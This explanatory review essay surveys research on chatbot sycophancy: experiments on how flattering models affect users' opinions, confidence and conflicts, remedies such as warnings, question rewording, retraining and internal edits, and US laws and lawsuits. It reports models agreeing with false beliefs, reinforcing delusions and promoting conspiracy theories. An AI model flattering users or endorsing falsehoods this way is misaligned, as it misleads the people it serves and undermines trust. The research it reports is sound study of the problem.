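*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* supports that reading. People who discussed policy or got help with emails rated an objective version of GPT-5.4-mini as less respectful and satisfying than the ordinary version. Two versions instructed to be more sycophantic scored no better than the ordinary one. Demand may therefore give companies little reason to make chatbots more flattering, but make it costly to offer less flattering ones.

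### Other evidence that chatbots moderate opinions

The best-known claim that AI moderates politics came from Burn-Murdoch's March 2026 Financial Times analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. It found that the leading chatbots all nudged people away from extreme positions, Grok towards the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left.

Burn-Murdoch used simulated users. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, each chatbot discussed 61 survey topics with them, and half had political views based on those of real Americans. In a critique for UnHerd (2026), the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch objects that Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the old opinion and 20% on the chatbot's reply. If a user is at 10 on a ten-point scale and the chatbot's reply is at 6, the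 new opinion is 9.2. The formula always moves the user towards the chatbot, even when a real person would not have changed their mind.

Rosen-Birch is less fair when he says the analysis ignored sycophancy, because Burn-Murdoch reports that the pull towards the centre remained when the chatbots knew a user's politics. Burn-Murdoch's analysis is therefore useful evidence about the positions chatbots take, including with partisans, but it isn't evidence that chatbots change anyone's mind.

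Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*) had 2,190 conspiracy believers discuss a theory of their choice with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them evidence against it. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*) extended the work to newer theories. Bittel (*DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*) reports that the chatbot also reduced belief in theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump.

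To find out why conversations with an AI reduce belief, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature of the conversation at a time. In one of their two experiments, belief fell by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.4 points among people who chatted with the AI about something unrelated. In the other, the standard chatbot reduced belief by 10.9 points, one told to inform rather than persuade reduced it by 11.6, and one that had to persuade without evidence or reasoning reduced it by 3.8. The experiment could have missed modest differences between the versions that used facts, but the effect was clearly smaller without facts.

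These participants started out about 80% sure of their theories, yet biased reading did not stop them from learning. The results also support Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation that information moderates people's views. But every version of the chatbot was meant to contradict the user or supply counterarguments. A believer who asks an ordinary chatbot for more evidence of a plot may have a very different conversation.

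Information from a chatbot does not always moderate people's views, either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that AI could also talk people into conspiracy theories. Telling the model to provide only accurate information greatly reduced this effect, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. Conversation with a chatbot can therefore strengthen or weaken such beliefs, depending on what the chatbot presents.

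### Why other experiments found harm

The disagreement comes partly from the control groups. Cheng and colleagues compared users whom the chatbot affirmed with users it criticised. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes a separate experiment with 1,099 people that used a neutral chatbot for comparison. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had used the neutral one. Blame is not the same as willingness to apologise, but the result suggests that criticism produced much of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found.

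Control groups can't explain everything, because Rathje and colleagues had one and still found that their sycophantic chatbot made political attitudes slightly more extreme. The ordinary model did not make them significantly more extreme. The sycophantic chatbot's effect is closer to Conlon and Schwardmann's result than the two papers' headline findings suggest.

The findings also depend on what researchers measure. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot moved people's confidence apart but not their choices, so an experiment would have found polarization only if it recorded confidence. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* found a similar split when 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week. The versions of the chatbot did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, but the objective version was more likely than the ordinary one to lower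 their confidence. Greater confidence may still do damage later, for instance if the office worker is too sure of herself to ask what the director remembers.

Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or self-image is at stake. Their participants divided training hours between two imaginary horses, a choice few people care deeply about. But personal stakes may not be the main difference between their study and Cheng and colleagues', which found that affirmation had a larger effect when people imagined a conflict than when the conflict was their own.

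A more likely difference is how much relevant information the chatbot has. In the 30 decisions, the task description contained most of the relevant facts, so the chatbot could point out a risk or a calculation that the participant had overlooked. In a quarrel, often only the other person knows the facts that might change the user's mind. The office worker's chatbot can suggest that her colleague may have been nervous, but it has no way to confirm it. If information offsets flattery, flattery should do more harm where the chatbot has less information. No experiment has tested this directly, for example by giving the chatbot the other person's account of the same conflict.

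Some harms would not show up in people's choices. In the three-week study of personal advice, for example, users of the sycophantic chatbot had slightly lower social satisfaction than users of the neutral one (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). They spent no less time with other people and were no more certain of their own views. A chatbot could therefore help someone make a slightly better decision about her savings while making conversations with her friends slightly less satisfying.

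## What changing the user and changing the model each achieve

If the office worker's own bias causes the harm, a warning or a better question should protect her even from an agreeable chatbot, but if the chatbot's agreement causes it, she needs a different chatbot. Trials of remedies are therefore evidence about causes, though a remedy can work without acting on the cause. Leung and Urminsky, for example, compensated for users' narrow search terms by broadening the results the search engine returned.

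A failed remedy is ambiguous too. If a warning has no effect, confirmation bias may not be the cause, or the warning may not have changed the bias. Researchers can infer the cause from a remedy's result only if the remedy changed the suspected cause and little else, and if they then measured what people believed or did. Most trials so far fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

### Warning people about flattery

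In the warning-label experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the two banners about sycophancy lowered participants' trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and their desire to use it again by 0.11 to 0.15. Their belief that they were in the right fell by only 0.08 or 0.09, which could be chance, and their willingness to make amends hardly changed. Participants who saw these banners felt as understood and validated as those who saw no warning.

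Participants who saw the banner rated the chatbot lower but still accepted its advice. The simulated informed user in Chandra and colleagues' model was much better protected, but it had up to 100 rounds to detect that the replies followed its opinions. Real participants learned from the banner only that the chatbot might agree with people who were wrong, so they still had to work out whether it was doing so with them.

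Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that flattery sways others while doubting that it sways them. If so, the warning failed because of a human bias, and its failure is not evidence against the confirmation-bias account. They also cite Marvel and Ju, who found that warnings did not stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions, and Puppart and Aru, who found that a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

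Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them can reduce its influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found this effect with a chatbot that changed people's support for a policy. Labeling the chatbot as AI did not reduce its influence in the same test. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and by 13.1 points with it, although 97.8% of the people who saw the label remembered it. Disclosing the intent to persuade may do less against flattery, because a flatterer argues for what the user already thinks, and the user may not feel that anyone is persuading her.

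People can also recognise flattery and still be influenced by it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Chan and Sengupta in which flattery shaped people's behaviour even when they knew it was insincere, much as the praise from Fogg and Nass's computer did. Dan Jurafsky, who worked on the conflict experiments with Cheng, says in The Indian Express' *Top AI chatbots endorsed harmful user behaviour in 51% of cases* that users know that models flatter them but not that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic. But users who know that chatbots flatter people in general may still not notice when one flatters them. Rathje and colleagues' participants judged the chatbot that took their side to be unbiased.

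### Asking a different question

Rewording looks more promising. For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and turned each into ten statements. Some statements were flat assertions, and others began with "I believe" or "I am convinced". Two AI graders scored the replies of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15.

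Replies to questions scored close to zero. Replies to statements scored about 3.6 points higher, or 24% of the scale, and scores rose as the user sounded more certain. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because the graders looked for things like excessive agreement, and a reply can hardly agree too much with someone who has not taken a position.

The researchers then tried three remedies on the statements. By their estimates, an instruction not to be sycophantic cut the odds of a higher score by about 46%. Having the model reword the statement as a question before answering cut them by about 62%, and having a separate model do the rewording cut them by about 81%.

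The improvement here was in the model's behaviour, even though any user can type a question instead of a statement. The claim under discussion stayed the same, and no human read the answers. In the most successful version, the user still typed her statement, and software reworded it before the answering model saw it. The result therefore fits the separate-harm account at least as well, because a model that ignored how sure she sounded would have given both wordings much the same answer.

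Rewording also has to hide the user's leaning, and a question can still reveal it, as in "He's taking credit, isn't he?" *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested such tag questions on 106 models and warns that a model tuned against one phrasing may seem fixed but still give way to a tentative user. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), one user who had noticed the problem recommended neutral questions that give no hint of the preferred answer. That takes discipline, and the office worker would have to leave out much of her story.

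Asking for the other side tests the user's contribution more directly, because it can change how the user thinks even if the tool stays the same. It helped in Leung and Urminsky's caffeine searches, but apparently no published experiment has tested whether it protects people equally well from a sycophantic chatbot.

### Retraining and editing the model

OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with GPT-4o, whose April 2025 update it had withdrawn. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* also mentions outside tests with similar results. Researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions. Dubois and colleagues also scored GPT-5 well below GPT-4o on sycophancy.

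A model can improve on one measure without improving on another. Across 54 models, Conlon and Schwardmann found that replies had not become less favourable to the user's side since 2024. Ye and colleagues warn that a fix that makes a model agree less with users' claims may not make it praise their character less. They also warn that a company can overlook whole kinds of flattery if its rules for the model describe only some kinds.

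Training can also make the problem worse. Researchers at Oxford retrained five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. According to Exame's *Chatbots simpáticos podem dar mais respostas erradas, segundo estudo de Oxford* (2026), the warmer versions made mistakes 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the originals and were about 40% more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Versions trained to be colder performed about as well as the originals, so knowing what increases flattery does not necessarily show how to reduce the usual amount.

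A method that drew press attention in October 2026 reduces sycophancy without retraining the model. Gabriel Perin of the University of São Paulo, working with researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, finds patterns inside a model that are associated with an unwanted behaviour and weakens them. Gazzetta's *Μεταπτυχιακός φοιτητής βρήκε τρόπο να περιορίσει τα ψέματα και την κολακεία*, a Greek news report, describes tests of these "training-free task vectors" on two small open models. On Meta's Llama 3.1, the sycophancy score fell from 92 to 15 out of 100, while general knowledge and mathematics stayed largely stable. The score for malicious answers fell further, from 95 to below 1. An edit that is too strong can make the model's answers incoherent, and nobody has shown that the method works on the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

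All of these results describe what models write. The best evidence of what happens to people is still Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. Inferring the cause from the remedy is fairly sound there, because the two chatbots differed by only one line of instructions and the researchers measured people's decisions.

### Four versions of one chatbot

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, a November 2026 study, shows that a developer's instructions can change a model a great deal but may have little effect on the user. The study compared the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic and objective versions. The objective version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, point out problems in the user's reasoning and hold its position unless the user offered evidence. The rows on opinions and confidence come from 200 people, who each discussed three policies with one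 of the four versions.

| | Objective | Ordinary | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers after repeated challenges** | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| **Replies that accepted the user's framing** | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| **Discussions that changed an opinion** | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| **Discussions that strengthened an opinion** | 19.0% | 28.3% | 28.0% | 26.4% |
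| **Discussions that lowered confidence** | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |

Without pressure from a user, all four versions answered 53% or 54% of general-knowledge questions correctly, so the instructions changed how the model treated the user but not how much it knew.

People's opinions did not show the steep differences seen in the first two rows. With the objective version, fewer people became more certain of their opinion and more became less confident. But confidence also fell more often with the strongly sycophantic version than with the ordinary one, which agreement alone would not predict. The overall difference in lowered confidence narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

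Even a clear fall in confidence could have come from the objective version's criticism rather than its lack of flattery.

In the second part of the study, 198 people wrote two emails, such as a complaint about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one version. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others. The emails improved slightly in every group, and their final quality did not differ significantly between groups. The tasks may have been too easy for honest criticism to matter much.

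### A model that stops listening

A chatbot can become less sycophantic by weighing the user's claims better, or just by resisting suggestions from any source. Shapira and colleagues tested which of these results from simple remedies, namely instructions not to defer to the user and, in open models, adjustments to the internal signals. They then measured how often each model adopted an answer from the user and how often it adopted one from a trustworthy source, such as a textbook. In half of the cases, the model's initial answer was wrong and the suggested answer was right.

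The remedies lowered both deference to the user and acceptance of the reliable source, whereas a good remedy would lower only the first. The more a remedy lowered one, the more it lowered the other, with a correlation of 0.87 between the two drops in commercial models and 0.90 in open ones. When the researchers deleted a tiny set of the internal weights that supported sycophancy, the model also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources, although its other abilities stayed largely intact.

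Suppose the office worker's chatbot has answered that her colleague forgot to mention her. She then pastes in an email in which he tells the director he did all the work himself. A chatbot changed by one of these remedies might be less likely to flatter her suspicion, but also slower to revise its answer in response to the email.

These were quick remedies. A developer who retrains a model on examples of both kinds may be able to keep the useful half. Better instructions may also help. In *SWAY* (2026), simply instructing models not to be sycophantic could increase agreement in a Llama model and make Claude models overcorrect. Prompting models to reason about how their answer would change under a different assumption brought sycophancy close to zero.

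### Do users want agreement?

On a five-point scale, participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The study did not vary agreement separately from tone, so participants may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. A politer version might have scored closer to the ordinary one.

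Earlier findings conflict on whether agreement makes people trust a chatbot more. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a chatbot more when it affirmed them, but María Victoria Carro (2024) found that people trusted a sycophantic one less on factual questions. Sun and Wang (2025) found that agreement raised trust in a cool chatbot and lowered it in a friendly one. The comparison and the task probably matter. An affirming chatbot looks good compared with one that condemns the user, and agreement is little use to someone who needs the right answer to a factual question.

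Some users do not want flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* describes people who changed ChatGPT's settings to make it blunter or switched to a more neutral rival. These people had noticed the flattery, but most of the novices in *Invisible Saboteurs* did not, so a company that waits for complaints will hear mainly from the users who need the least protection.

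### Who should act

If AI flattery is confirmation bias through a new interface, the remedy is for schools and employers to teach people to ask open questions and look for the other side. The results of the warnings and the short literacy lesson are discouraging, but longer training in specific habits might do better.

If AI flattery is a separate harm, developers should have to test their models for it and fix what they find. An auditor could ask the same question with and without the user's opinion and compare the answers, as researchers already do. The audit would need more than one score, because a model can pass a test of factual questions and still side with every user who describes a quarrel with a friend. It would also have to check that the model still accepts a correction when the user is right.

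Lawmakers have mostly started with disclosure and protections for children. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), twelve American states passed laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026. California's *SB 243* (2025) requires operators to disclose that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. That may keep users from being deceived about what they are talking to, but a banner with a similar disclosure had no detectable effect on flattery's influence in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

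A New York bill, S9051B, goes further by naming sycophancy as a safety violation in products aimed at minors, according to the technology news site AlgeriaTech. It passed a state senate committee in February 2026, with a planned start date of January 2027. Such a rule needs a definition of sycophancy, but experts disagree about whether softened feedback counts.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. PPC Land's article on the complaint, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, describes sycophancy as a designed feature of GPT-4o. It also mentions a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio proves little by itself, because the right answer to many questions is yes. OpenAI says several training changes combined to produce unintended flattery in its April 2025 update.

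Eight more states filed separate suits in October. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they are suing under consumer protection and public nuisance law, alleging that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable in ways that reinforce dangerous beliefs. RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026) quotes a press release in which Arizona's attorney general wrote of "a trained tendency toward agreement". The states want court orders changing how ChatGPT operates, along with penalties and damages. No court has yet found the allegations to be true.

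The dispute over causes matters to these cases, but it does not settle who should act. OpenAI could argue that a particular user already held the belief and would have found support for it anywhere. Randomised experiments show that agreement affects people on average, so they do not refute this argument about one person. A legislature does not have to resolve that question before acting. Carmakers have to fit seat belts even though drivers cause most crashes, because one change to the car protects every driver, including careless ones. Similarly, software that rewords a loaded statement before the model answers could protect users who never learn to ask neutral questions.
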